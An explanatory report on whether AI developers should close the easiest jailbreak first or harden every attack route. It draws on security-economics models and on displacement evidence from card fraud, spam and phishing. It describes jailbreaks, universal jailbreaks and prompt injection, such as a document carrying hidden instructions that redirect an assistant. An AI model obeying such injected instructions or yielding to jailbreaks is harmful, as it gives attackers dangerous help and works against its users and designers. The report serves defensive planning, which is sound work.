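# Should AI safety effort target the weakest point or the whole attack surface?

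## What is the choice, and what does it depend on?

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large sample of written text and then writes new text in reply to what a user types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do AI agents, which also take actions for a user, such as running code or sending email. A model that can help a student with chemistry can also help someone make a poison, so developers add safeguards to stop it from giving dangerous help. People keep finding ways around these safeguards. No developer can close every way around them at once, so each has to decide where to put its effort first.

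Suppose a developer's testers have found a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anyone can copy this one from a web forum and have it working in ten minutes. The testers suspect that there are dozens of other jailbreaks they haven't found, each of which would take a skilled person days or weeks to work out, but they don't know how many. The developer can afford to pay engineers either to close the forum jailbreak or to make every kind of attack somewhat harder, but not both.

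In computer security, the attack surface is all the ways an attacker could make a system fail. The attack cost of a way in is the money, time or skill an attacker needs to make it work. The weakest point is the way in with the lowest attack cost at a given moment, and closing it makes some other way in the weakest.

### Safeguards and attacks

A developer first trains a model on general text, which gives it a wide range of abilities, including some the developer doesn't want it to have. Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches the model to refuse or behave safely. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes two common forms, in which developers show the model examples of ideal answers or reward it for the kinds of answer people prefer. Attackers can then try to recover the abilities this training holds back, for example with a jailbreak.

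Filters work from outside the model. An input filter checks a request before the model reads it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Many filters are themselves trained models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trained its filters on artificial examples it generated from written rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework and forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a treaty category that includes nerve agents.

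Developers have other places to spend money too. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts defences against jailbreaks by whether they apply to the prompt, the model, or the system around the model. The last group includes limits on an agent's tools and monitoring while the product runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers a similar range and adds sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments for models under development. Work on "the safeguards" could therefore mean quite different things, some of which affect far more attacks than others.

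The two main kinds of attack relevant to this report are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, explain that a jailbreak sets the user against the intentions of the model's designer, while a prompt injection sets an outsider against the user. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, give the example of an assistant reading a document that contains both the information the user needs and instructions that redirect the assistant, so an innocent request can trigger the attack. According to NIST, the underlying flaw is that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Databases have had a similar flaw for decades.

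Some jailbreaks work on only one request, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares universal jailbreaks to master keys. Testers use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. In one public challenge, Anthropic gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research group FAR.AI, sets the threshold at more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. A jailbreak that worked on eight in ten requests in a domain would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

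Percentages of this kind are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. It helps to check which of the two a figure measures. A system with a low rate per attempt may still be poorly protected. If an attack works on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries it fifty times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

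The rate also depends on how hard the tester tried. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to how the target responds. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the particular defence. Timm and colleagues, who use the word "dynamic" for attacks that search against a live target, distinguish the two by whether the method observes the target's answers and adjusts to them. An AI system that rewrites a prompt once, without seeing how the target replies, is still producing a static attack. A test with static attacks can show that a developer has closed the holes on a list, but only an adaptive test shows how hard it would be for an attacker to find a hole that is not on the list.

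### Two strategies

The case for fixing the weakest point first is that most people who want something from a model will use the cheapest method that gets it. In a model by Böhme and Moore (2010), two researchers in the economics of security, the attacker picks whichever threat costs least to carry out, and attacks only if the attack is profitable. Suppose, with invented prices, that the forum jailbreak in the opening example costs $10 of somebody's time and the next cheapest method costs $5,000. If the developer spends its whole budget on doubling the cost of the second method, attackers still pay $10. If it closes the first, they pay $5,000. Until the developer closes the cheapest way in, spending money elsewhere doesn't raise attackers' costs. The same argument applies more generally to weakest-link systems, which fail as soon as any one of their parts fails.

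The argument looks much worse if the next jailbreak costs $20. The developer then spends its budget on closing the first and raises the price of misuse by only $10. It can close the second next quarter, but attackers will turn to a third. Böhme and Moore also describe this cycle of attackers finding holes and defenders plugging them. Someone who expects the cycle to continue will want to spend on measures that raise the cost of many attacks at once, including ones nobody has found yet. For example, Timm and colleagues recommend that developers protect against combinations of common attacks and build defence in depth, which means arranging several safeguards so that an attack must get past all of them.

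Both strategies rest on the premise that attackers look for the weakest point. Timm and colleagues give as a reason for caution that attackers "search for the weakest link", and someone who favours fixing the weakest point first would say the same. The two sides disagree about what happens after the defender fixes it.

This choice is easily confused with an older question in computer security, which is whether a defender should look ahead for weaknesses or wait and respond to attacks. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) describe looking ahead as the conventional wisdom and defend a careful form of waiting, in which the defender gradually moves money towards whatever attackers have used. They distinguish this from rushing to fix whatever broke last. A developer that fixes the weakest point first could take either approach, by hiring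 testers to find that point or by letting attackers reveal it. If it waits, it spends nothing on attacks that never come, but somebody has to suffer an attack before it responds.

### The four facts that decide it

The better strategy for a given system depends on whether the defender knows which point is weakest, whether attackers will move to another point once it is fixed, whether a fix stops one attack or many related ones, and whether a single breach is enough to cause the harm.

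Fixing the weakest point first requires knowing which point that is. In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender ranks threats by what it expects each to cost an attacker, while the attacker knows the true costs. A defender who has dealt with the two cheapest threats may therefore prepare for the third on its list when the fourth is actually cheaper. Ranking threats is especially hard for language models because there are so many possible inputs. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and calculated that there were more than 100 million valid ways to combine them. They built 1,500 of these combinations to test. The forum jailbreak in the opening example is the easiest one the developer knows about, but an easier one may exist. Barth and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the defender learns of a weakness when an attacker uses it, which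 only helps a developer whose monitoring is good enough to detect the attack.

After a repair, attackers may switch to another method or target, which is called displacement. Whether they do depends on who they are. If the people using the forum jailbreak can only copy and paste, closing it may well end their misuse, because they can't use jailbreaks that take more skill. A group with money and patience will probably lose only a week. Attackers may also leave for another company's model, in which case the developer's own record improves but the public is no safer. Barth and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently discouraged attacker might go after a different organisation or start a legitimate business. Those outcomes are very different for the public, but a single developer would see the same thing in its own logs.

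How much a repair covers can matter more than which weakness the developer picked. Majumdar and Chavan point out that blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working. They represent the attack surface as a set of attacks, X, and the attacks that the current defence stops as another set, D. The attacks in X but not in D still work. A repair may add one prompt to D or many related ones. An attack family is a set of attacks that exploit the same flaw, so one repair could stop them all. Timm and colleagues apply the same idea from the attacker's side. They expect developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so they write new prompts that use the same mechanisms. In the opening example, blocking the forum text removes one member of a family, but repairing the flaw it exploits may also stop many of the more difficult jailbreaks that worried the developer's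 testers, in which case the two strategies call for the same work.

Finally, the choice depends on the kind of harm. Some damage, such as spam or petty fraud, builds up breach by breach, so a defender can lose a few rounds, learn from them and still come out well. Barth and colleagues' argument for learning from attacks explicitly requires that no single attack be catastrophic. Their example of a tolerable loss is a theft of credit card numbers, which a business can survive. They also require that the defender can move its budget around without penalty. The developer in the opening example fails that condition because it has money for only one programme of work and cannot change course if it has guessed wrong. If the harm is a working method for making a biological weapon, the developer also fails the first condition, because closing the jailbreak afterwards does not undo the release of the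 method.

It can be unclear what counts as one breach. Building a weapon requires answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that unlocks only one of them may not be enough. In June 2026 the US government issued a directive to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic classed the jailbreak behind the directive as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026). That description counts in the company's favour only if a narrow breach is much less serious than a universal one. This is plausible when causing harm takes many steps, but less so when a single answer is enough.

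### Weakest is not the same as most dangerous

The weakest point is the one that takes an attacker the least effort to exploit, which may not be where a successful attack does the most harm. A jailbreak that anyone can use might only make a model swear, while one that takes an expert a month might produce real help with a pathogen. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks release only minor bad behaviour and others a wide range of harmful outputs. A developer that always fixed the jailbreak that was easiest to use, whatever it led to, could spend years preventing swearing. Fixing the weakest point first makes sense among routes to the same harm, but developers need another way to choose between harms.

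An attacker's gain is different from the harm to everyone else. Barth and colleagues measure an attack by dividing the attacker's payoff by the attacker's cost, which is a sensible way to predict where attackers will go but does not measure what others lose. A prankster, for example, may get a good deal of satisfaction from making a model swear, even though this does little harm. Proposals for rating the severity of jailbreaks try to separate these quantities. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that grades ease of deployment alongside the capability a jailbreak provides and its scope. The developer with the forum jailbreak would need to find out what it unlocks before treating its ease of use as a reason to hurry.

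## What does the economics of security recommend?

Economists studied a version of this choice before anyone applied it to computers. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how much of a public good a community gets when its members contribute separately. A public good is something everyone shares whether or not they helped pay for it, such as a flood wall. Economists had usually assumed the contributions add up, but Hirshleifer pointed out that some goods are only as large as the smallest contribution, while others are as large as the biggest. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these three cases to computer systems and examined who shirks when several people share the work.

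*Secure or Insure?*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, gives examples of all three. The sum of the computers' efforts matters when an attacker wants to slow down a file that many computers are sending in pieces. The lowest effort matters for a levee, because one low point can flood everyone behind it, and for a company network that one weak password can open. The highest effort matters when someone wants to suppress a document, because people can still get it as long as one computer serves it.

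A developer may face all three cases at once. An attacker who wants one harmful answer from a language model needs only one method that works, so defending against the alternative methods is the lowest-effort, or weakest-link, case. Two filters in a row are closer to the highest-effort case, because an attack that gets past the weaker filter still has to get past the stronger one. The total amount of spam a model helps people write is closer to the case where efforts add up. The advice to fix the weakest point first comes from the lowest-effort case and is strongest there.

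To see why, let s1 to sn be the attack costs of n ways in, and measure security, S, by the least an attacker has to pay:

S = min(s1, ..., sn)

If the first route is the cheapest and the defender spends enough on some other route to raise its cost by d, the first route still costs s1 and every other route costs at least that much. S is therefore still s1, however large d is, and the spending gains the defender nothing. If two routes tie for cheapest, the defender has to raise the cost of both to increase S.

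Real cases can lie between the minimum and the sum. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to the original paper, wrote the total as X = w1x1 + w2x2 + ..., with the contributions ranked from smallest to largest. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it is the weakest-link rule, and weights that fall gradually give the cases in between. Misuse of language models probably falls in between, since not every attacker knows the easiest jailbreak. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, for example, a unit of money spent on the easiest route is worth twice as much as one spent on the second and five times as much as one spent on the third, so the easiest route still comes first, but spending on the others does some good.

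### Levelling the routes

Suppose three routes to the same harm cost an attacker 10, 40 and 100, and each unit the defender spends raises the cost of one route by 1. If the defender spends 30 units on the cheapest route, its cost rises to 40, level with the second, and the attacker must pay 40. If the defender spreads the 30 units evenly, the routes cost 20, 50 and 110, and the attacker pays only 20.

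With 50 units, the defender should strengthen the weakest route first, but has to notice when it is no longer the weakest. Putting all 50 on the first route raises it to 60, but the attacker then switches to the second, which still takes only 40 to attack. It is better to put 30 on the first route and use the remaining 20 to raise the first two together, which brings both to 50.

Whether 50 is enough depends on how much success is worth to the attacker. If it is worth 60, the defender has to bring every route up to 60, assuming that an attacker who would only break even stays away. That takes 50 units on the first route, 20 on the second and none on the third, or 70 in all. Spreading the units evenly would take 50 on each route, or 150 in all. In general, bringing every route up to a level T takes the sum of the shortfalls, which are T − si for each route below T and zero for the rest.

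Security gets more expensive as the defender buys more of it. Raising the minimum by 1 costs one unit between 10 and 40, two units between 40 and 100, and three units above 100. Above 100 the defender is spreading money evenly across the routes, so the two strategies are less opposed than they seem. The defender reaches even spending much sooner when the routes start out nearly level. If one route costs 10 and fifty others cost 12, the defender closes the gap with two units, and each further increase of 1 costs 51. A filter that raised all the routes by 1 at once would then be worth up to 51 units.

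Attackers may also have a budget to divide. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) sets out the standard game for this case, in which the defender keeps the system safe only by committing more resources than the attacker at every node. An attacker with 10 units can put them all on one node, so to be certain of holding fifty nodes, a defender needs more than 10 units on each, or more than 500 in total. A defender with less has to accept some chance of losing, but can randomize its allocation so that the attacker can't predict where the gaps are.

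### The price of deterrence

In the levelling example, an attacker pays a fixed price and then succeeds for certain. People who attack language models more often keep trying until something works. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) models such an attacker. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and one success is worth G. After y attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^y, and the attacker chooses y to maximize the expected gain minus the cost of the attempts.

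The attacker gives up once s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, falls to 1 − e^(−c/G). This is roughly c/G, the cost of an attempt divided by the prize, when the prize is relatively large. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the "Price of Deterrence". In one of their examples, the prize is ten times the cost of an attempt, and the attacker makes about two attempts on an undefended system, each with a 75% chance of success. As the defender lowers the success rate to 24%, the number of attempts nearly doubles because more are worth making. Below 24%, the number falls, reaching zero at a success rate of about 10%. The chance of a breach falls throughout, from about 93% with no defences to 63% when attempts peak. A developer that counted attacks in its logs might therefore mistake partial progress for a worsening of security.

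The formula is discouraging for chatbot defenders because attempts are so cheap. If an attempt costs one cent of computing and success is worth $100, the defender must push the success rate below about one in ten thousand to deter a rational attacker. A system that blocks 99% of attempts still lets through about 100 times too many.

Ebel and Mitra find that a defender does best by spending enough to deter the attacker, spending some lesser amount, or spending nothing. Small changes in the system's initial vulnerability can shift the best choice from full deterrence to no spending. They compare this with a well-known earlier result by Gordon and Loeb, who left out the attacker's response and found that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. When the attacker can respond, the best amount to spend can approach the entire potential loss.

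### Targets of unequal value

All the routes so far led to the same harm. When the harms differ, the defender should equalize the expected losses instead of the attack costs. Azim and Abdallah (2024) work this out for two sites in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, building on a game they credit to Powell. The defender splits a budget R between the sites. The attacker sees the split and strikes the site where the expected loss is greater.

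Losing the first site costs the defender 1, and losing the second costs A. In their worked case, spending r on the first site brings the chance of a successful attack there down to e^(−r), and the remaining R − r works the same way on the second. The expected losses are then e^(−r) and A × e^(−(R − r)). Since the attacker picks the larger, the defender wants the larger to be as small as possible, which happens when the two are equal. Solving for r gives

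r = (R − log A)/2

A defender with a budget of 10 and two equally valuable sites spends 5 on each. If the second site is worth ten times as much, the defender spends about 3.85 on the first and 6.15 on the second, and the expected loss is about 0.021 at either site. An even split would leave an expected loss of 0.067 at the more valuable site, roughly three times as much.

If the budget is small, the defender may have to leave one site unprotected. With a budget of 2 and the same tenfold difference in value, the expected loss at the valuable site is still 1.35 after the defender spends everything on it, while the unprotected site can lose at most 1. By this reasoning, the easy jailbreak that only makes a model swear might deserve no money as long as the developer can still reduce the chance of something much worse. The result assumes that the attacker wants whatever the defender most fears,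 which fits a terrorist better than a fraudster or a prankster.

Defensive spending can also reveal where a defender is weak. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who knows which sites are weak when the attacker doesn't. Spending more on a weak site reduces the loss from an attack there, but it may also show the attacker where to strike. A developer that suddenly tightened its filters around one laboratory technique would face the same dilemma.

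### The iterated weakest link

The calculations above assume that the defender knows what each route costs an attacker, but developers rarely do. Böhme and Moore designed their iterated weakest link model for defenders who lack this knowledge. They first presented it in 2009, with online crime such as payment-card fraud and phishing in mind. They use it to argue that a defender who is unsure where the weak points are should often wait for attackers to reveal them.

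The defender owns an asset worth $1 million that earns 5% a year, or $50,000. It faces 25 threats, whose expected cost to an attacker rises in steps of $1,000 from $15,000 to $39,000. A successful attack transfers 2.5% of the asset, or $25,000, from the defender to the attacker. The game lasts 25 rounds, which are easiest to think of as years.

The defender first chooses which threats to guard against. The attacker then uses the cheapest threat left open, if attacking is profitable. After seeing the attack, the defender can either add a defence against that threat before the next year or accept the loss. Each time the defender adds a defence, the attacker moves on to the next cheapest threat, until none is profitable.

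Each defence costs $1,000 a year, and defences also get in one another's way. In units of $1,000, the yearly cost of k defences is

k + (ρ/2)(k² − k)

The second term is ρ times the number of pairs of defences, which is k(k − 1)/2 for k defences. In the base case ρ is 0.1, so every pair adds $100 a year. The twentieth defence forms a pair with each of the previous nineteen, so it adds $1,900 a year through this term, compared with $100 for the second. This increase is plausible for filters, because it is hard to run several without blocking innocent requests.

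Suppose first that the defender's ranking is exactly right. Threats 1 to 10 cost the attacker between 15 and 24 and bring in 25 each, so all ten are profitable. The eleventh costs exactly 25. Böhme and Moore's defender blocks that one too, in case an attacker who would only break even attacks anyway. The 11 defences cost 11 + 0.05 × 110 = 16.5 a year and save 25, a return of 51.5%.

A partial defence is worse than none, because nine defences cost 12.6 and the attacker still takes the 25 through the tenth threat.

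### What uncertainty does

Böhme and Moore then let the true cost of each threat vary around the defender's estimate, with a standard deviation of σ thousand dollars. At σ = 1, a threat that the defender expects to cost $25,000 costs between $24,000 and $26,000 about two times in three. They compare a defender who can buy defences only at the start with one who can add more after each attack.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
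|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys once: number of defences | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys once: years with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Buys once: return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| Can react: defences at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Can react: years with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Can react: return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

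A little uncertainty leads the one-time defender to buy a twelfth defence as a margin of safety, but a lot of uncertainty leads it to buy none. Fourteen defences cost 23.1 a year and fifteen cost 25.5, so fourteen is the most the defender could buy for less than the loss of 25 it is trying to prevent. At σ = 4, fourteen defences still leave about a 36% chance that one of the other eleven threats is cheap enough to use. This adds an expected loss of about 9, bringing the total to about 32, compared with 25 for doing nothing.

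A defender that can react avoids this problem because it doesn't need to guess. It guards against the threats it is surest about and adds other defences once attacks show where they are needed. At σ = 1, it starts with nine defences, compared with twelve for the one-time defender, and earns a return of 52.8% instead of 31.2%, even though it suffers more attacks. At σ = 4, it starts with seven, while the one-time defender gives up. Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the breaches in the news may be side effects of sensible spending rather than failures of engineering.

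The advantage shrinks if changing defences is expensive. When Böhme and Moore add a sunk cost that the defender pays for each change, a defender facing moderate uncertainty buys more protection at the start. By the same logic, a developer that can respond to an attack by quickly changing a filter has more reason to delay retraining a model than one that can respond only by retraining.

Barth and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from much weaker assumptions. Their defender has no estimate of what attacks cost, and their attacker knows the defender's whole strategy and may act irrationally. They prove that a defender who learns from past attacks can do only a limited amount worse than the best fixed defence. So the case for reacting doesn't depend on Böhme and Moore's numbers.

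### Work before release

In the iterated weakest link model, the defender starts with a system that already has weaknesses. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) adds two earlier stages, in which the developer reviews the design and tests the code. These stages reduce σ, because the developer learns where the weak points are, and make the ladder of attack costs steeper, because the developer removes some of the cheap attacks.

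In their example, each design review is 60% effective and each test 30%. They set the step from one threat to the next at the square root of 1 + 0.6 × (number of reviews) + 0.3 × (number of tests). With 8 reviews and 24 tests, the step is the square root of 13, or about 3.6, up from 1. The threats now cost 15, 18.6, 22.2, 25.8 and so on, and only the first three are profitable for an attacker. The developer therefore needs 3 defences after release instead of 11. The saving is large because the developer pays for defences every year but for reviews only once.

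This is the closest these models come to a case for hardening the whole attack surface. The developer doesn't know, or need to know, which threats it is making more expensive. But Heitzenrater and colleagues chose the square root to give diminishing returns and didn't fit it to data on real software. They also assume that the developer correctly fixes every flaw it finds, though they acknowledge that this often isn't so. Their repair costs come from ordinary software engineering, where a survey put the cost of fixing a flaw in operation at 100 to 1,000 times the cost at the requirements stage. That ratio may not hold for a language model, because its developer can't fix a flaw by correcting a line of code.

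### Testing the assumptions

Heitzenrater and colleagues point out that Böhme and Moore's argument for spending too little at first depends on much the same conditions as Barth and colleagues' argument, including that no attack is catastrophic. In the base case of Böhme and Moore's model, an attack takes a fortieth of the asset, and the defender can lose that much every year and still keep half of its $50,000 annual income.

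Defences in this game also work perfectly and forever. Suppose instead that each one has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. All eleven would then hold only 57% of the time. A one-time defender would pay 16.5 for them and still expect to lose about 10.8, for a total of 27.3, when doing nothing costs 25. At a failure rate of about 4% per defence, the whole programme is already no better than doing nothing. Small failure rates compound like this in weakest-link systems generally, and they are a serious problem for safeguards on language models, which often stop one wording of an attack and miss another. A defender that can react is better off, but it may have to pay for the same repair several times.

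The 25 threats are also a complete list. The defender may be wrong about their order but knows what they all are, so it can always choose to defend against every one. A developer whose model accepts any text as input has no such list. The effort an attack requires also changes over time. A jailbreak that took weeks to work out may take the next person only minutes once it is on a forum.

Raising the stakes can lead the defender to buy no protection at all. Suppose an attack takes 4% of the asset instead of 2.5%. The attacker then gains 40, so all 25 threats are profitable, since even the most expensive costs only 39. Closing them all costs 25 + 0.05 × 600 = 55 a year, while an attack costs the defender 40. Closing only some achieves nothing. The defender therefore accepts the attack every year and still keeps 10 of its 50 in income. The switch comes fairly early. At a loss of 31 the defender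 needs 17 defences, which cost 30.6 and are just worth buying, but at 32 it needs 18, which cost 33.3, so it buys none.

More valuable assets therefore get less protection over part of the range. The model assumes that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so a bigger loss also makes more threats profitable. That assumption is reasonable for theft but not for the worst misuse of AI, because the damage from a biological weapon could be enormously larger than anything its maker gained. The number of routes the defender has to close depends on the attacker's gain, but whether closing them is worthwhile depends on the harm. If the prize were 40 and the harm 10,000, paying 55 to close them would clearly be worthwhile for anyone who had to bear the harm.

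### Harm to other people

But the developer usually doesn't bear the loss from an attack. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's private costs and say that public policy may have to make up the difference. Grossklags and colleagues show how large that difference can get. They separate protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, from self-insurance, such as keeping backups, which reduces the loss after one. In their formula, a fully insured firm loses nothing in a breach and so gains nothing from protection. An AI company could similarly limit its own losses with good lawyers and a quick apology, but neither would help the people a weapon has injured.

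Böhme and Moore's figures let us estimate how much harm to others it would take to overturn the case for waiting. At σ = 1, the one-time defender pays 18.6 a year for its twelve defences and loses an average of 0.6 to attacks, a total of 19.2. The published return for the defender who can react implies that it spends about 15.4 and loses 1.5, a total of 16.9. Waiting therefore saves the defender 2.3 a year, but it also raises the share of years with an attack by 3.7 percentage points. If each attack does more than about 63 units of harm to other people, two and a half times the defender's own loss, the added harm to others exceeds what the defender saves by waiting. Many kinds of fraud might do less harm than that, but help with a weapon that kills people would do far more.

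Averages of this kind also obscure the chance of suffering any attack at all, which matters most when harm is irreversible. In the table, the defender who buys once is attacked in 2.4% of years and the one who can react in 6.1%. The 2.4% is the chance that any of the thirteen open threats is profitable. If one is, the attacker uses it every year, and if none is, the attacker never attacks. The defender who can react suffers each profitable threat once and then closes it. Starting with nine defences, it has about a 93% chance of at least one successful attack over the 25 years. If a leaked method does all its damage the first time, the risks to compare are 2.4% for the defender who buys once and 93% for the one who can react.

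A developer that can't tolerate even one such attack has to rely on testers to find its weak points instead. It also lacks Böhme and Moore's complete list of threats, so it can't buy all the defences and assume it is safe.

Their defender can also give up the asset. In the example with a 4% loss, full protection would turn an income of 50 into a loss of 5, while accepting the attacks leaves a profit of 10. A defender who counts only its own money will therefore carry on unprotected. If the attacks do more than 10 a year of harm to other people, society would be better off if the defender gave up the asset, leaving aside any benefit to customers beyond what they pay. For an AI developer, giving up the asset could mean withholding one dangerous capability, or offering it only to vetted customers, while still selling access to the rest of the model.

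## Do attackers move when one route is closed?

In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker always moves on to the next profitable threat. Real attackers sometimes move on and sometimes give up. The case for fixing the weakest point first depends heavily on how many give up. Researchers have studied this for card fraud, spam, street crime and terrorism, but for AI there are only scattered cases.

An attacker displaced from one route can try another method on the same target, use the same method on another target, or wait and try again later. Someone whose jailbreak stops working might write a new one, take the old one to another company's model, or test it again when the developer releases a new version. Criminologists also describe an opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which protecting some targets also makes others safer. Burglars who hear about new locks on one street may avoid the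 next street too.

Dividing the rise in attacks elsewhere by the fall at the closed route gives a rough measure of displacement. If a repair stops 100 attacks at one route and 40 reappear at others, displacement is 40% and the repair has still prevented 60. It is hard to tell how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

### Card fraud after Chip and PIN

Between 2003 and 2006, British banks put chips in their payment cards and asked customers to type a PIN in shops instead of signing. A chip is much harder to forge than a magnetic stripe, and a thief with a stolen card usually doesn't know the PIN. The table shows losses on UK cards in millions of pounds. The figures for 2004 to 2008 come from the payments association APACS, as reported by Electronic Payments International. Those for 2010 come from PYMNTS, and those for 2025 from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

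| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, phone and mail order | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 226.9 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 47.6 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 44.4 | 109.8 |
| Identity theft | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 54.0 |
| Cards intercepted in the post | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 365.4 | 594.9 |

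From 2004 to 2008, losses on lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell by £123 million. Losses on the other three types rose by £228 million, so the rough measure gives displacement of about 185%. Böhme and Moore note that the banks had correctly predicted the fall but hadn't foreseen how quickly fraudsters would change tactics.

This figure is almost certainly too high, because people were also buying much more online. From 2001 to 2008, according to APACS, losses on internet, phone and mail orders rose by 243% while online shopping rose by 524%. Losses per pound of online shopping therefore fell by about 45%. Some of the extra remote fraud would have happened even if the banks had kept signatures, but nobody can say how much, because there was no control group without Chip and PIN.

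Counterfeiting rose for a different reason. Anderson and Murdoch (2014) explain in *EMV* that customers had previously used their PINs only at cash machines. Once customers also typed PINs in shops, criminals could collect them, along with card details, from tampered terminals and make magnetic-stripe copies of the cards. The copies worked in countries that hadn't yet adopted chips, and The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) reported that fraud abroad on UK cards nearly doubled in two years. So the repair pushed criminals towards an existing route and also made that route easier to exploit. A defender who only ranked the remaining weaknesses by difficulty would have missed the second effect.

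Between 2008 and 2010, counterfeit losses fell by 72% and remote losses by 31%, bringing total card fraud to its lowest level since 2000. UK Finance credits the long decline in counterfeiting to the spread of chips around the world, which left fewer places to use a copied magnetic stripe. A study of Chip and PIN that ended in 2008 would have found a costly failure, but extending it to 2010 would have shown a success.

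The remote route stayed open and accounted for 71% of card losses in 2025. Banks have made it harder to use by sending customers one-time passcodes, and criminals have responded by tricking customers into revealing them. Criminals defrauded 2.2 times as many cards in 2025 as in 2016, so far more customers now have to deal with a fraud. But the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, and criminals took slightly less money in total. This defence looks useless or worse if judged by the number of cases, but it did quite well if judged by the money stolen per case.

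### Spam and phishing

Spammers have usually moved faster than card fraudsters. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Google's *2008* (2009) put the drop in spam at 70%. By late January, spam had risen 156% from its low point, to about 77% of its old level. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) dated the full recovery to the second half of March, four months after the shutdown.

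If spam recovered fairly steadily, the shutdown spared people about six weeks' worth of it. That is a good result from disconnecting one company, but it was a one-off. According to eWeek, Google also thought that spammers were rebuilding in ways that would make another such shutdown harder. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and found that, after the shutdown, blacklists of known senders caught a smaller share of the remaining spam. The blacklists had been most useful against the botnets that McColo's closure had stopped.

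A change in the rules for Chinese web addresses had even less effect on the total. Spammers need web addresses to send people to, and anyone could once register one ending in .cn for one yuan, or about 10 to 15 US cents. In December 2009 the Chinese registry began to require paper documents, and the lowest price rose to about $10. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, found that spammers stopped registering .cn addresses at once, used up their stockpile over about six weeks, and moved to Russian addresses ending in .ru. From mid-January, they were registering .ru addresses at the rate they had previously registered .cn ones.

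The total volume of spam didn't change, so displacement was close to 100%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the low cost of switching and the ready supply of alternatives. They saw a similar result when eNom, a large seller of web addresses, agreed to take down rogue pharmacies' addresses. By March 2010, Russia was about to introduce rules similar to China's, and Krebs on Security (2010) predicted that the spammers would move again.

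Phishing gangs set up fake bank websites, and banks ask hosting companies to remove them. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, followed several thousand such sites and found that typical ones stayed up for an average of 62 hours. One gang, responsible for about half the reported addresses, had set up its web addresses to switch automatically to other machines when a hosting company took one down. Its sites lasted an average of 95 hours.

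Removal still limited the damage. Moore and Clayton estimate that a site collected details from 18 people if it stayed up for one day and from 8 more on each further day, so taking it down after one day instead of seven would protect 48 people. But because a site collects the most details on its first day, a gang that can easily launch a new site every day, with a new batch of emails, loses little from prompt removal. A developer that closes each jailbreak within a day of its appearance could face the same problem if users can find a new one every day.

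An attacker may also move to something worse. Enders and Sandler (1993) found in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* that after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but assassinations rose, as did other kinds of hostage-taking. A defender who counted only hijackings would have seen a clear success. Counting all attacks together would still be inadequate, because assassinations and hijackings do different kinds of harm.

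### What studies of ordinary crime found

Spammers, fraudsters and terrorists are unusually persistent, so these cases may make displacement look more common than it is. Criminologists have studied a wider range of offenders. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. They concluded that displacement usually does not happen, and that when it does, it tends to be smaller than the reduction in crime.

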